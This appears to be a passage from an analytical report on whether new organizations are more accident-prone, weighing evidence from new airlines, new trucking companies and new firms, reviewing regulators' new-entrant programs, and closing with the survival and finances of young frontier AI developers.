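The most detailed figures by age come from *New Airlines Illustrate Long-Standing Problems in FAA's Inspection Program* (1996), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The report covers 1990 to 1994 and counts an airline as new for its first five years of scheduled service. It excludes airlines that had already operated as air taxis, so its definition fits new organizations better than the earlier definitions do.

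GAO distinguished accidents from incidents. An accident kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft. An incident is any other event that affects or could affect safety, such as an engine malfunction or a temporary loss of directional control. GAO also separated large airlines, which mostly flew jets, from commuter airlines, which generally flew smaller aircraft.

| Year of operation | Large airlines: departures | Accidents | Incidents per 100,000 departures | Commuter airlines: departures | Accidents | Incidents per 100,000 departures |
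|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27,030 | 0 | 3.7 | 196,631 | 1 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 112,435 | 1 | 12.5 | 331,735 | 1 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 115,325 | 0 | 7.8 | 421,158 | 4 | 11.6 |
| 4 | 14,826 | 2 | 33.7 | 377,405 | 2 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 26,021 | 1 | 19.2 | 539,073 | 1 | 4.8 |
| All new airlines | 295,637 | 4 | 11.5 | 1,866,002 | 9 | 7.6 |
| Established airlines | 33,539,748 | 102 | 5.1 | 16,943,588 | 78 | 5.8 |

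New large airlines had 1.35 accidents per 100,000 departures, more than four times the established airlines' rate of 0.30. But the new airlines' rate is based on only four accidents, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.37 to 3.46. Their true rate could have been anywhere from slightly higher than the established airlines' rate to more than ten times as high.

At the established airlines' accident rate, the new airlines would have had about 0.9 accidents on average in 295,637 departures, and about a 1.3% chance of four or more. With two accidents instead of four, their rate would still have been more than twice as high as the established airlines' rate, but chance would have produced two or more accidents about 23% of the time. The four accidents also happened at only three airlines, and if one badly run airline can have several accidents, the interval understates the uncertainty.

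New and established commuter airlines had almost the same accident rate, at 0.48 and 0.46 accidents per 100,000 departures. But the new airlines had only nine accidents, so the uncertainty interval for their rate is wide, from 0.22 to 0.92. Their true rate could have been about half that of established airlines or about twice as high.

GAO's combined accident rates were 0.60 for new airlines and 0.36 for established ones, but commuter flights made up 86% of the new airlines' departures and only 34% of the established airlines'. Commuter flights were more dangerous at established airlines too, so the mix of flights exaggerates the effect of age. If new airlines had matched the established rate for each type of flight, they would have had about 9.5 accidents instead of 13. The actual number was 37% higher, but chance alone would produce 13 or more about one time in six. GAO had already concluded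 in a 1988 report that accidents were too rare to reveal statistically significant differences between similar airlines.

Incidents are much more common than accidents, so they allow a better comparison. With the same adjustment for the type of flight, new airlines would be expected to have 123 incidents, but they had 176, or 43% more. The difference is too large to be chance if incidents are independent, though a few bad airlines could account for a lot of it. Incidents matter less than accidents, but some of the same weaknesses, such as poor maintenance, probably lead to both.

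More than half of the new airlines had no incidents, compared with about a fifth of the established ones. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Report Says Lapses in Oversight of New Airlines Illustrate "Long-standing Problems"* (1997) attributes the difference to established airlines flying more. Counting airlines with clean records would therefore make the new ones look safer, even though they had more incidents per flight.

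For all new airlines together, the incident rate was 5.4 in the first year, about the same as for established airlines. It rose to 9.5 in the second year and 10.8 in the third, then dropped to 5.5 by the fifth. This rise and fall resembles the liability of adolescence more than the liability of newness. The pattern comes mainly from the commuter airlines. The large airlines had their highest rates in the fourth and fifth years, but each of those rates is based on only five incidents. Some of the rise after the first year could also come from better reporting. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airline safety, acknowledged that airlines might not report every incident, and a new airline may need time to learn what to report.

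The largest difference seems to be in violations of safety rules. The FAA took enforcement action against new large airlines about eight times as often per departure as against established ones. However, it also inspected them about three times as often, once every 20 departures rather than every 66, and more frequent inspections uncover more violations. Per inspection, the new airlines still received about 2.6 times as many enforcement actions.

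### A safety learning curve in trucking

Trucks crash far more often than planes, so chance has less effect on comparisons between trucking companies of different ages. *Background to New Entrant Safety Fitness Assurance Process* (2000), by the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center, describes four studies of new trucking companies. Corsi and Fanara carried out the first in 1988, using federal reviews of companies that hauled freight for hire. They compared the companies by when the government had certified them to operate.

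| Date of certification | Crashes per million miles | Effective control of driving hours | Driver safety training | Vehicle inspection procedures followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 1980 | 0.55 | 37% | 34% | 41% |
| July 1980 to December 1984 | 0.62 | 35% | 32% | 47% |
| January 1985 or later | 0.81 | 17% | 17% | 29% |

The newest companies crashed about 47% more often per mile than the oldest. They were also about half as likely to have a system for controlling drivers' hours or a safety training program. These are safety routines, meant to find, prevent or contain harm, so the study comes closer than the airline comparisons to testing whether new organizations lack them. Companies in the middle group, with roughly three to six years of experience, had nearly caught up with the oldest.

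Corsi and Fanara called this pattern a safety learning curve. However, they compared different companies at about the same time rather than following the same companies as they aged, so the pattern could also come from careless companies closing early.

Later studies had trouble reproducing the result for crashes. In 1995 the Volpe Center, with help from Corsi, looked at a broader group of companies. Those in their first year had 0.51 crashes per million miles, and those more than ten years old had 0.41. But crash rates fell steadily with age only among companies like those in the original study, not among businesses that carried their own goods, such as a furniture maker with its own trucks. The researchers later found two errors in their method. They had counted only preventable crashes, and the government had changed its definition of a crash partway through the period.

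In 1998 the Volpe Center corrected these errors and analyzed crashes in two ways. The most experienced companies usually had the lowest crash rate, but the rate rose and fell between age groups instead of declining steadily. Serious violations of safety rules did fall steadily with age. Safety management violations dropped from 129 per 1,000 drivers in a company's first year to 3 after eight years. We would expect a clearer decline in crashes if following those rules prevented many of them, so new companies may have learned to satisfy inspectors faster than they learned to drive safely.

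The company ages in these studies were also unreliable. The researchers measured age from the date a company entered a federal register, but some companies had operated for years before they registered. Counting experienced companies as new makes any real difference between old and new companies look smaller, which could have hidden a learning curve for crashes. But the analysis of violations used the same dates and found a very large difference, so wrong dates are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

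The fourth study, in 2000, used a federal scoring system. About 48% of the companies registered for less than two years had crash scores in the worst quarter, compared with 24% of older companies. The Volpe Center concluded that new companies have more crashes and that a learning curve exists. That conclusion is stronger than the four studies justify. Many new companies had too little data to be scored, and a new company that had already crashed was probably more likely to receive a score than one that had not, which would make new companies look worse.

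*New Entrant Training and Testing* (Stowe, 2024), a presentation for the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, reports that new companies were involved in 4.6% of fatal crashes of large trucks and buses in 2017 and 7.4% in 2022. This share can rise simply because new companies operate more of the trucks. For example, if a truck from a new company were always 1.9 times as likely to be in a fatal crash as a truck from another company, new companies would account for 4.6% of fatal crashes with about 2.5% of the trucks, and 7.4% with about 4%. The increase therefore does not show that new companies became more dangerous, or even that they were more dangerous than others to begin with.

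The same presentation also compares about 174,000 companies that had recently completed the agency's monitoring program for new entrants with a random group of older companies of similar size. Over two years, the recent entrants had 8.6 crashes per 100 vehicles and the older companies had 4.3. For fatal crashes, the rates were 0.26 and 0.14. This is probably the best evidence that young trucking companies crash more, because the groups are large and the companies in them are similar in size. The main weakness is that the rates are per vehicle, not per mile. A new company with one truck and a loan to repay may drive that truck much further than an older company would. The comparison also leaves out new companies that closed or lost their permission to operate before completing the program, and these could have been the most dangerous.

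### Injuries at new firms

Fewer researchers have studied whether workers at new firms get hurt more often. *IWH study reveals gaps in health and safety knowledge about new businesses* (Institute for Work & Health, 2026) reports that a search of academic and other sources found very little on programs to make new businesses safer.

Seabury, Mendeloff and Neuhauser (2014), in *Is Occupational Injury Risk Higher at New Firms?*, studied workers' compensation claims from 2001 to 2005 at Pennsylvania firms with a single workplace. They found little overall relation between a firm's age and injuries that made workers miss work. If anything, newer firms had fewer of these injuries. The only earlier firm-level evidence they knew of came from Ontario, where Tompa and Fang had found that firms reported 13% more such injuries in their first two years. That increase is small compared with the doubling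 of crashes in trucking.

When Seabury and colleagues looked only at Pennsylvania firms that had reported at least one injury in 2000, the risk in later years did fall with firm age. They suggest that many new firms do not report their injuries. A firm that has filed a claim knows how to file one, so its later records are probably more complete. If so, the full sample makes new firms look safer than they are.

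New firms can also look more dangerous because they are smaller, if the comparison includes only firms that had an injury. Suppose half the firms of every age are dangerous, with a 10% yearly chance of injury for each worker, and the other half are safe, with a 1% chance. New firms have 3 workers and old ones have 100. In a given year, nearly all of the dangerous old firms and 63% of the safe old firms have an injury, compared with 27% of the dangerous new firms and 3% of the safe new firms. Among the firms with an injury, the average risk for a worker is 9.1% at new firms and 6.5% at old ones, although the average across all firms is 5.5% for both ages. The gap appears because a large firm will usually have an injury even if it is safe, while a small firm that has had an injury is more likely to be dangerous. The comparison therefore needs to hold size constant.

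Underreporting is still plausible. Robson (2026), in *How new businesses get their start in workplace health and safety*, surveyed 351 new businesses with employees in Ontario. Only a third said they had registered with the province's workplace insurance board, which employers are supposed to do within ten days of hiring someone. If an unregistered business has an accident, the injury may never appear in the board's records. The sample does not represent all new businesses, but registration was low enough to cast doubt on any study that counts insurance claims. The 13% that Tompa and Fang found could be too low for the same reason.

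### New workers and small workplaces

A new organization usually has inexperienced workers, a small workforce and little money, any of which could cause accidents in an organization of any age. If inexperienced workers are the problem, an old company that replaces half its staff will also become more dangerous. If small size is the problem, new companies that start large should be no more dangerous than old ones.

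*Health and safety for small businesses*, an Ontario government guide, says that new and young workers are more likely to be injured in their first month of a job than at any other time. Seabury and colleagues cite several studies in which workers with more time in the job made fewer injury claims.

Suppose a worker has a 0.6% chance of injury in the first month on the job and 0.2% in each later month. An established company that replaces a fifth of its staff each year would have about 2.48 injuries a year per 100 workers. A new company with the same turnover, whose original staff all start on opening day, would have about 2.88 in its first year, or 16% more. The difference would disappear in the second year. Inexperienced workers could explain much of an effect as small as the one in Ontario, but probably not a crash rate that is still twice as high after a trucking company has completed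 a monitoring program.

Established organizations can also have many new workers. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1988) reports that US airlines hired almost 7,000 pilots in 1986, up from fewer than 700 in 1980, and that commuter airlines lost many experienced pilots to the major airlines. If this continued into the 1990s, new and established commuter airlines could both have had many recently hired pilots, which may help explain why their accident rates were almost the same.

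Mendeloff, Nelson and colleagues (2006) found in *Small Businesses and Workplace Fatality Risk* that the smallest workplaces had the highest rates of fatal accidents. Once they controlled for the size of the workplace, the size of the firm that owned it had little effect. A large company's small depot is therefore about as risky as a small company's only depot, which suggests that an experienced parent company does not provide much protection.

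Small workplaces may be more dangerous because their safety routines are weaker. The Institute for Work & Health's *Weaker OHS procedures, policies explain small employers' higher injury risks* describes a 2015 survey of about 1,800 workers in Ontario and British Columbia. Workers at small firms faced more hazards and had weaker safety policies and procedures. Once the researchers controlled for these differences, small and large firms had the same injury risk. But the survey relied on workers' own reports, and someone who has just been injured may judge their employer's procedures more harshly.

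The agency found that recent entrants in trucking had twice the crash rate of older companies of similar size, so size cannot explain the difference. Size may explain more of the difference in aviation. According to Rose, the 20 largest commuter airlines had about half the passenger death rate of commuter airlines overall.

### Fast growth, money trouble and contractors

FAA officials told GAO that they did not know why new airlines had more incidents, but suggested that some had added planes faster than they could train staff and maintain the fleet. This would explain why incidents peaked in the second and third years. If an airline with one experienced mechanic grows from two planes to twenty, most of its mechanics will be new, and the experienced one will have little time to teach them the procedures.

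The clearest case is ValuJet, which grew from 2 planes to 47 in about two years. An FAA inspection in October 1994 found 35 violations, including a plane that had made more than 140 flights with a leaking hydraulic line. The next detailed inspection, in September 1995, found 58. The airline was less than three years old when the crash happened, but few older airlines could have expanded that quickly without similar problems. Neither GAO nor Barnett and Higgins compared new airlines that grew quickly with new airlines that grew slowly, so rapid growth as the explanation remains a plausible guess.

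The evidence linking accidents to finances is better. Rose studied 35 large airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that those with higher profits had fewer accidents the following year. An increase of five percentage points in operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, was associated with about 5% fewer accidents and more than 15% fewer fatal ones. Among the smallest airlines in the sample, it was associated with about 20% fewer incidents. If that relation holds over a wider range, a small airline with a margin ten points below another's would have about 56% more incidents, which is more than the difference between new and established airlines in GAO's figures.

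A nearly bankrupt company may be less safe because its owners have little left to lose. If an airline is worth $10 million and a crash would lead to $200 million in uninsured claims, its shareholders can lose only the $10 million, so they may spend too little on preventing crashes. The same applies to any new company with little capital. Insurance and the fear of losing passengers have the opposite effect, so we can't tell from theory alone whether financial trouble makes companies less safe.

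Savage points out that three-quarters of Rose's data come from before deregulation, when profitable airlines may have been safer because they could afford modern jets sooner. The effect on accidents was only marginally significant and did not appear among the largest airlines. In a 1986 survey by a pilots' union, 10% of pilots said their airline frequently pressured them to fly when required equipment was out of order, and another 40% said it sometimes did. Pilots at airlines that were losing money were more likely to say that deregulation had harmed safety. The union had its own interests in the debate, and Savage does not treat the survey as unbiased.

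Accident rates nevertheless kept falling in the early 1980s, when many airlines were in financial trouble. Savage suggests that safety may be partly a stock that a company builds up in good years. An old airline that runs short of money still has well-trained pilots and carefully maintained planes, so it can cut spending for some time before accidents increase. A new airline has not built up such a stock, so if Savage is right, the same financial trouble should make it dangerous sooner. Nobody seems to have tested this.

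GAO was also concerned that airlines lose control over work they contract out, such as maintenance. Contractors let a new company buy mature routines instead of developing them, but the company still has to check the work. The ValuJet fire began among oxygen generators that a maintenance contractor had sent as cargo without the required safety caps. This explanation has the least evidence, however, because established airlines also use contractors and GAO did not compare accident rates with and without them.

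### Do safety routines come with time?

Inexperienced staff, fast growth and lack of money can each make an old organization dangerous too. Missing safety routines are closer to what Stinchcombe meant by newness, but organizations may not develop them as they get older. Corsi and Fanara's figures suggest that trucking companies do develop them within a few years, or that companies without them close.

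Robson's survey is less encouraging about the first few years. Robson asked owners and managers about nine basic steps, such as finding out what the law requires, training all employees in safety and making a fire plan. By Robson's measure, 36% of the businesses had not begun to manage safety, although about half of all the businesses regularly exposed workers to hazards. The businesses had been registered for an average of 24 months, and the older ones were no more likely to have begun.

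Owners who knew more about workplace safety and felt more confident managing it were considerably more likely to have started doing so. The survey cannot show which came first, since writing a safety policy also teaches an owner about the subject and builds confidence. It also had a low response rate and left out the least hazardous industries. But its results fit the evidence on survival from American ventures and law firms, where experience in the particular business helped more than general experience. Many of the owners said their most useful information about safety came from personal sources, such as previous jobs. An owner who has worked for a careful employer can set up a fire plan in the first week, which someone who has never seen one may still not have done two years later.

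## How have safety regulators treated new entrants, and did it work?

Regulators can check a new company before it starts, inspect it more often afterwards, train its managers, or keep it on probation until it earns full status. American regulators have tried all of these on airlines or trucking companies, and they also keep newly chartered banks under closer supervision for several years. The reasons some of these schemes went wrong are fairly clear, but the number of accidents they prevented is much less clear, because regulators rarely compared new companies in a scheme with similar ones outside it.

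### Two authorizations for a new airline

A new American airline needs permission from two offices before its first flight. The Office of the Secretary of Transportation assesses whether the airline has competent managers, enough money and a willingness to follow the rules, according to GAO. The FAA certifies that the airline's manuals, aircraft, facilities and staff meet federal safety standards.

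These checks can keep out applicants with no experience or no money. But a new airline's staff have not yet practiced the routines in its manual, so the checks cannot show how well pilots and mechanics will work together once the airline flies every day. ValuJet passed both checks before it started flying in 1993. Two years later, FAA inspectors found that its maintenance manual conflicted with federal regulations and that it had no program for monitoring its own maintenance.

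### Closer inspection of new airlines

In the early 1990s, the FAA's national guidelines treated new and established airlines alike, but local offices could decide which airlines to inspect more closely. They inspected large new airlines about three times as often as large established ones, but GAO found almost no difference among commuter airlines.

The FAA's inspection rates for new airlines bore little relation to the airlines' safety problems. Seventeen large new airlines accounted for 85% of the incidents and enforcement actions in their group. The FAA inspected one of them once every two departures and another once every 66. ValuJet's incident rate was 40% above average, but the FAA inspected it about a third as often as large new airlines in general. Officials suggested a possible explanation, which was that some airlines flew mainly to airports far from their inspectors' offices.

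The inspections may still have helped. If inspectors visit troubled airlines more often and their visits reduce the trouble, the two effects can cancel out and leave no visible pattern. The better conclusion is that the FAA was not targeting its inspections well. GAO also interviewed 37 inspectors, and 16 said gaps in their training made them less effective. One had asked for a course on Airbus planes when an airline started flying them, and received it two years after the airline went out of business.

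The FAA was also slow to act on what it found at ValuJet. The two most serious violations from its October 1994 inspection, broken cargo door locks and the leaking hydraulic line, led to a fine of $8,500. In February 1996 the FAA began a special review of the airline, and a preliminary report on May 6 listed 130 findings. The crash came five days later. Faster action might not have prevented it, since the fire started among cargo from a contractor, but the FAA knew the airline had serious problems.

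After the crash, an FAA review recommended closer surveillance of every new airline for at least its first five years, with periodic checks of its management, finances and operations. The head of the FAA endorsed the recommendation. By 2005, the FAA had begun using data on trends and problems to choose extra inspections for airlines outside the group of older carriers. GAO considered this a key strength, although the basic inspection program still lacked a structured way to identify risks.

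New airlines still need both authorizations. Since 2018 the FAA has also required all scheduled airlines that fly larger aircraft, new or old, to run a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing hazards.

### Probation for trucking companies

Before 2003, a new American trucking company could operate for years without attracting attention from federal safety officials. The computer system that helped them choose companies to review needed 30 months of data to flag one, according to Truckinginfo's *Study Shows Safety Learning Curve for New Carriers*. In 1999 Congress created the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) and told it to set minimum requirements for new companies. The law also required the government to consider making applicants pass an exam before they could operate.

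FMCSA issued a rule in 2002 that created an 18-month probation but no exam. Applicants only had to certify on a form that they knew the safety rules. They could then start hauling freight, and an auditor would examine their records at some point during the probation. FreightWaves' *The Safety Audit Comes After the Trucks Are Already Rolling* lists what the audit covers, including drivers' hours, drug and alcohol tests, licenses, vehicle maintenance and crashes.

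The audit has to rely on records because most new companies are too small for their crash counts to show whether they are safe. Figures in FMCSA's *Overview of Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Safety Training Research* (2015) imply that roughly 5% of new companies with one truck have a crash during their 18-month probation. A company with twice that risk would still have about a 90% chance of finishing probation without a crash.

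In 2008 FMCSA made the audit stricter. A company now fails automatically for certain violations, such as having no drug and alcohol testing program or using a driver without a valid license. A company that fails must submit a plan to correct the problems.

Even companies that complete the program later have about twice the crash rate of older companies of similar size. Kelly Stowe, the FMCSA engineer who presented this comparison, said that educating companies before they start could prevent some of the crashes (FreightWaves, *Crash data involving new truck, bus drivers getting worse*).

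The comparison shows that the program does not make new companies as safe as old ones, but it cannot show whether the program helps. We would need to know how often the same companies would have crashed without it, and because the program is compulsory, there is no untreated group to compare them with. The graduates had 8.6 crashes per 100 vehicles. The comparison with older companies would look the same whether the program had reduced that rate from 12, preventing more than a quarter of their crashes, or had prevented none.

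FMCSA could measure the effect of the audit itself by choosing audit dates at random. If it audited half of new companies in their third month and the rest in their twelfth, it could compare the two groups' crashes in the months between.

### Training trials in Montana

The federal government also paid for two trials of training for new trucking companies in Montana. In the first, in 2005 and 2006, an instructor spent half a day with the owner or manager of each of 221 companies. The instructor then encouraged them to prepare the records an auditor would want to see and to go through a practice audit. Just over half did so.

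FMCSA compared the trained companies with new companies in nearby states. The table shows how often drivers from both groups crashed between January 2006 and August 2009, including crashes they had while working for other companies. The rates by employer are calculated from the published counts. The last row adjusts the figure for untrained companies because inspectors in different states look for different things.

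| | Trained, did the homework | Trained, no homework | Not trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 117 | 104 | 6,434 |
| Crashes per 100 drivers | 6.1 | 6.5 | 11.2 |
| While working for the new company | 4.0 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| While working for other companies | 2.2 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| Roadside inspections that took a driver or vehicle out of service | 18.3% | 24.9% | 24.5% |

Drivers from trained companies had about 44% fewer crashes than the others, but about three-quarters of that difference came from crashes that happened while drivers were working for other companies. Drivers from trained companies may have had fewer of these crashes partly because they spent less time working elsewhere. Some were probably owners who had taken the course themselves and kept what they learned. Still, if training a company's manager were the main cause, we would expect the largest benefit at that company. Montana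 may instead have had safer roads or more careful drivers than the other states.

The training looks better when crashes are counted per truck. The trained companies had 6.0 crashes per 100 trucks, compared with 9.9 for the untrained ones. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but this comparison has the same two weaknesses. The trained companies were all in Montana, and they had volunteered, so they may have been more careful from the start.

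FMCSA took the homework as a sign that a company had adopted a safety culture. Companies that did it had much better inspection results than those that didn't, but their drivers crashed about as often. Volpe Center researchers had similarly found that violations fell steeply as companies aged, while crashes did not. Preparing good records and driving safely may be largely separate skills.

The second trial, from 2010 to 2012, taught managers in groups, added advice on running a business and made them agree to do the homework. Stowe reports that 6.5% of the trained companies became inactive within 600 days, compared with 22.5% of untrained ones. Stowe also says that the trained companies had "nearly 30% fewer crashes per driver", but the rates were 0.067 and 0.085, so the correct figure is 21%. Measured the other way, the untrained companies had 27% more crashes per driver. The difference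 was significant only at the 90% level.

These results also exclude 39 of the 243 participating companies because they did not finish the practice audit. An owner who is already thinking of giving up has little reason to prepare for an audit, so leaving these companies out makes the training seem to help survival more than it did. The evaluation was also not independent. Western Transportation Institute (2016) describes a plan for an independent evaluation of the first course, which Sage Technical Services taught, but the SAGE Corporation prepared the published results.

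The most useful finding from the second trial may be that the share of eligible companies accepting the training fell from 59% near the beginning to 8% by the end. FMCSA attributes the drop largely to having made its audits easier to pass, which it did because it had a backlog and wanted fewer correction plans to review. Among untrained companies, the audit failure rate fell from 39% in 2011 to 17% in 2013. Owners who no longer feared the audit saw little reason to prepare for it. FMCSA concluded that voluntary training would not be enough.

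The falling failure rate also shows that a regulator's own statistics can mislead. The audit had become easier, but an outsider might have thought that new trucking companies were quickly becoming safer.

### The missing exam

FMCSA (2009) asked for public comments on whether new companies should pass an exam before they start. Congress made the exam compulsory in 2012 and set a deadline of April 2014, which FMCSA missed. After the agency missed several more targets, its latest was to publish a notice in November 2026. FreightWaves describes this notice as a request for more comments, without any rule text, so an exam is still a long way off.

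Supporters of an entry exam argue that owners should know the rules before putting a truck on the road. An owner who doesn't know about the drug testing requirement may operate for months without a testing program before an auditor notices. Opponents reply that an exam tests knowledge rather than practice, and could keep out good owner-drivers while dishonest applicants find a way around it. They also point out that a company has no driving records to audit before it starts driving, but regulators could still test knowledge first and audit records later.

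The stronger objection is that knowing the rules may not prevent many crashes. The Montana results suggest that companies can do better on inspections without a matching fall in crashes. An exam would cost much less than a serious crash, so it may be worth having even if it prevents very few. But it is unlikely to close most of the safety gap between new and old companies.

Established companies have their own reasons to support stricter entry rules. In a white paper on reforming the agency, the Truckload Carriers Association, a trade group, called for a knowledge test, vetting before a company begins operating and an on-site examination during its probation (TCA 2026). These measures could improve safety, but they would also make it harder for new competitors to enter the market.

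### Deciding which companies to watch

Rules for new companies work only if regulators can tell which companies are new. Some trucking companies with bad safety records, known in the industry as chameleon carriers, close and register again under another name. *Catching chameleons* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) describes two bills in Congress, the SAFE and REVOKE acts, that would make them easier to catch. The REVOKE Act would let the transportation secretary inactivate certain registrations immediately, according to FleetOwner's *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules* (2026). Overdrive's *FMCSA advances New Entrant proficiency exams rulemaking* reports that the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) is also introducing Motus, a registration system with more identity checks.

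Chameleon carriers are experienced but dangerous companies that register as new ones. For them, another 18 months of probation is a minor burden compared with the benefit of a clean record. They also distort the statistics, because some of the crashes blamed on newness involve companies that aren't new.

An airline's age is a rough guide to its risk. Of the 190 enforcement actions against large new airlines in GAO's figures, 141 involved 10 of the 29 airlines, and 8 airlines had none. Inspecting all 29 equally would waste effort on the better ones. But incident rates alone are a poor way to decide which airlines to inspect. One new airline's rate was more than 80 times the average for new airlines because it had a single incident in 150 departures. Inspection findings are more useful early on, since inspectors can find a missing maintenance program before anything goes wrong.

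Regulators can also limit how fast a new company grows. When the FAA let ValuJet fly again in September 1996, the airline could start with up to nine planes and add up to six more within days, compared with 47 before the crash. A similar limit in 1994 would have given its managers and mechanics more time to catch up with its fleet. GAO's figures cannot show whether such limits reduce accidents, but they address the danger of rapid growth, which a fixed probation period does not prevent, since a company can grow more than twentyfold before the period ends.

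## How likely are young AI developers to survive?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. The table lists eleven of the best-known companies founded since 2015 to do this or come close to it. None has closed outright, but four have lost their independence. Most of the others are so young and well funded that we can learn little from their survival.

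### Eleven companies and their fates

Each company's status is as of the date beside it. The amounts come from announcements and press reports, and some include debt or money that investors had promised but not yet paid.

| Company | Founded | Money raised | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | More than $150 billion | Independent, preparing to list its shares (November 2026) |
| Anthropic | 2021 | More than $50 billion privately, then $81.3 billion from its stock market listing | Independent, listed (November 2026) |
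| Character.AI | 2021 | About $190 million | Founders joined Google under a licensing deal (August 2024); still runs its chatbot app |
| Inflection | 2022 | About $1.5 billion | Most staff joined Microsoft under a licensing deal (March 2024); turned to business software |
| Adept | 2022 | About $415 million | Founders and many staff joined Amazon under a licensing deal (June 2024) |
| xAI | 2023 | More than $35 billion | Merged into SpaceX (February 2026) |
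| Mistral | 2023 | About €2.8 billion | Independent (September 2025) |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Funding from its founder's hedge fund, High-Flyer | Independent of outside investors (December 2025) |
| Reflection AI | 2024 | About $2.1 billion | Independent (October 2025) |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | About $7 billion, plus a reported $5 billion from Nvidia | Independent (August 2026) |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | $2 billion, with about $5 billion more in preparation | Independent (November 2026) |

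Inflection, Adept and Character.AI stopped being frontier developers through hiring and licensing deals, in which a large company hires the founders and the researchers it wants and pays the start-up for the right to use its models. The start-up passes much of the money to its investors and carries on with the remaining staff. The large company acquires no shares, which may help it avoid a merger review. The British competition authority nevertheless decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, but cleared it.

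Investors may not see such a deal as a failure. Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in the Character.AI deal, around fourteen times what the company had raised. But Stinchcombe's argument is about whether organizations survive, and the people who had learned to train models together no longer existed as an organization.

The xAI merger was different because Elon Musk already controlled both companies. xAI is now the SpaceX Super Intelligence group. In November 2026, the group laid off about 60 people who worked on its image and video tool, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

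### How little eleven companies can show

The eleven companies existed for a combined total of about 37 years, counting each one until it lost its independence or reached the date in the table. Four lost their independence, which is a rate of about 11% a year. If one company's loss of independence doesn't affect another's chances, the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 28%. After ten years, almost three-quarters of developers would still be independent at the lowest rate in that range, and about 4% at the highest.

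The absence of closures is a little more informative. If these companies had closed as often at each age as the 2013 cohort of American establishments, we would expect about five closures by now, and the chance of seeing none would be below 1%. But the list contains companies that became well known, mostly by raising a lot of money, so it omits a team that tried and failed to raise its first $50 million in 2022. Business registers miss early failures in the same way.

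All four exits came in the third year after founding, although the companies together spent only about 5 of their 37 years at that age. This looks like a liability of adolescence, but three of the four companies started within a few months of each other, in late 2021 and early 2022, and made their deals within five months of each other in 2024. A single wave of hiring by Microsoft, Amazon and Google would produce the same pattern even if age had no effect, so these three exits may be closer to one event than to three.

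Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab all have founders who came from OpenAI, so they began with some of the same routines and contacts. That kind of start helped the young law firms that Phillips studied. None of these three companies has failed, but three companies with founders from the same firm are weak evidence for a general rule.

### Honeymoons that cost billions

Safe Superintelligence is the clearest case of a company in its honeymoon, still relying on its endowment. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it with two others in June 2024. In July 2026 it was valued at $32 billion and had no product or revenue, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia just invested in a company that sells nothing* (2026). Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use, had just agreed to make a "substantial" investment.

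智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) cites press reports that Nvidia would invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever's company, which had already raised $7 billion. LinkedIn listed 33 employees, so the earlier funding came to more than $200 million per person.

A company that isn't looking for customers can't fail for lack of them. Suppose half of such companies have a sound research plan, and the unsound ones close only when their money runs out in the fifth year. After three years all of the companies are still open, so the chance that any one of them is sound is still 50%. If the money had instead lasted only one year, and half of the remaining unsound companies had closed in each of the next two years, a survivor would have an 80% chance of being sound.

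Spending on computing can greatly shorten a honeymoon. Safe Superintelligence expects Nvidia's investment to let it expand its computing power tenfold within a year. If a company with $12 billion spent $300 million a year on computing and nothing else, its money would last forty years, but only four if it used ten times as much computing at the same unit price. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that the company might be close to showing its first product, which would give outsiders something to judge besides its founders' reputation.

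Outsiders can already judge Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, because it released Inkling, its first model trained from scratch, in July 2026. According to 董, in *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型*, the company was earlier valued at $12 billion, and its own test results put Inkling behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI and behind some Chinese ones.

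Investors remained interested, and by September the company was discussing a valuation of at least $40 billion, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, reported an expected round of $5 billion to $6 billion. Investors may value the company's service for customizing models more than Inkling's test scores. We would also expect their continued interest under the honeymoon argument, since favorable beliefs can outlast a disappointing early result.

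Two of the youngest companies therefore depend heavily on Nvidia as both an investor and a supplier. If Nvidia had a bad year and stopped investing, both companies could run short of money at once, however different their research was.

Money also protects a company better against bankruptcy than against losing its people. Inflection announced a $1.3 billion round in June 2023, and most of its staff left for Microsoft nine months later. Adept said it made its own deal partly to avoid the effort of continuing to raise money for large models. Daniel Gross, one of the three founders of Safe Superintelligence, left in June 2025, and RB.RU's *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (2026) reports that some founders of Thinking Machines Lab have gone to competitors. The random walk model, in which a firm fails only when its capital runs out, doesn't cover a company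 that stops developing AI while it still has hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Where the money was going in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have enough revenue for their accounts to give some indication of their financial health. The table uses figures from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The adjusted operating margin is operating profit as a share of revenue, with profit calculated without certain costs that the company leaves out, such as pay in shares.

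| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, second quarter | −150% | 19% |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | −109% | 15% |

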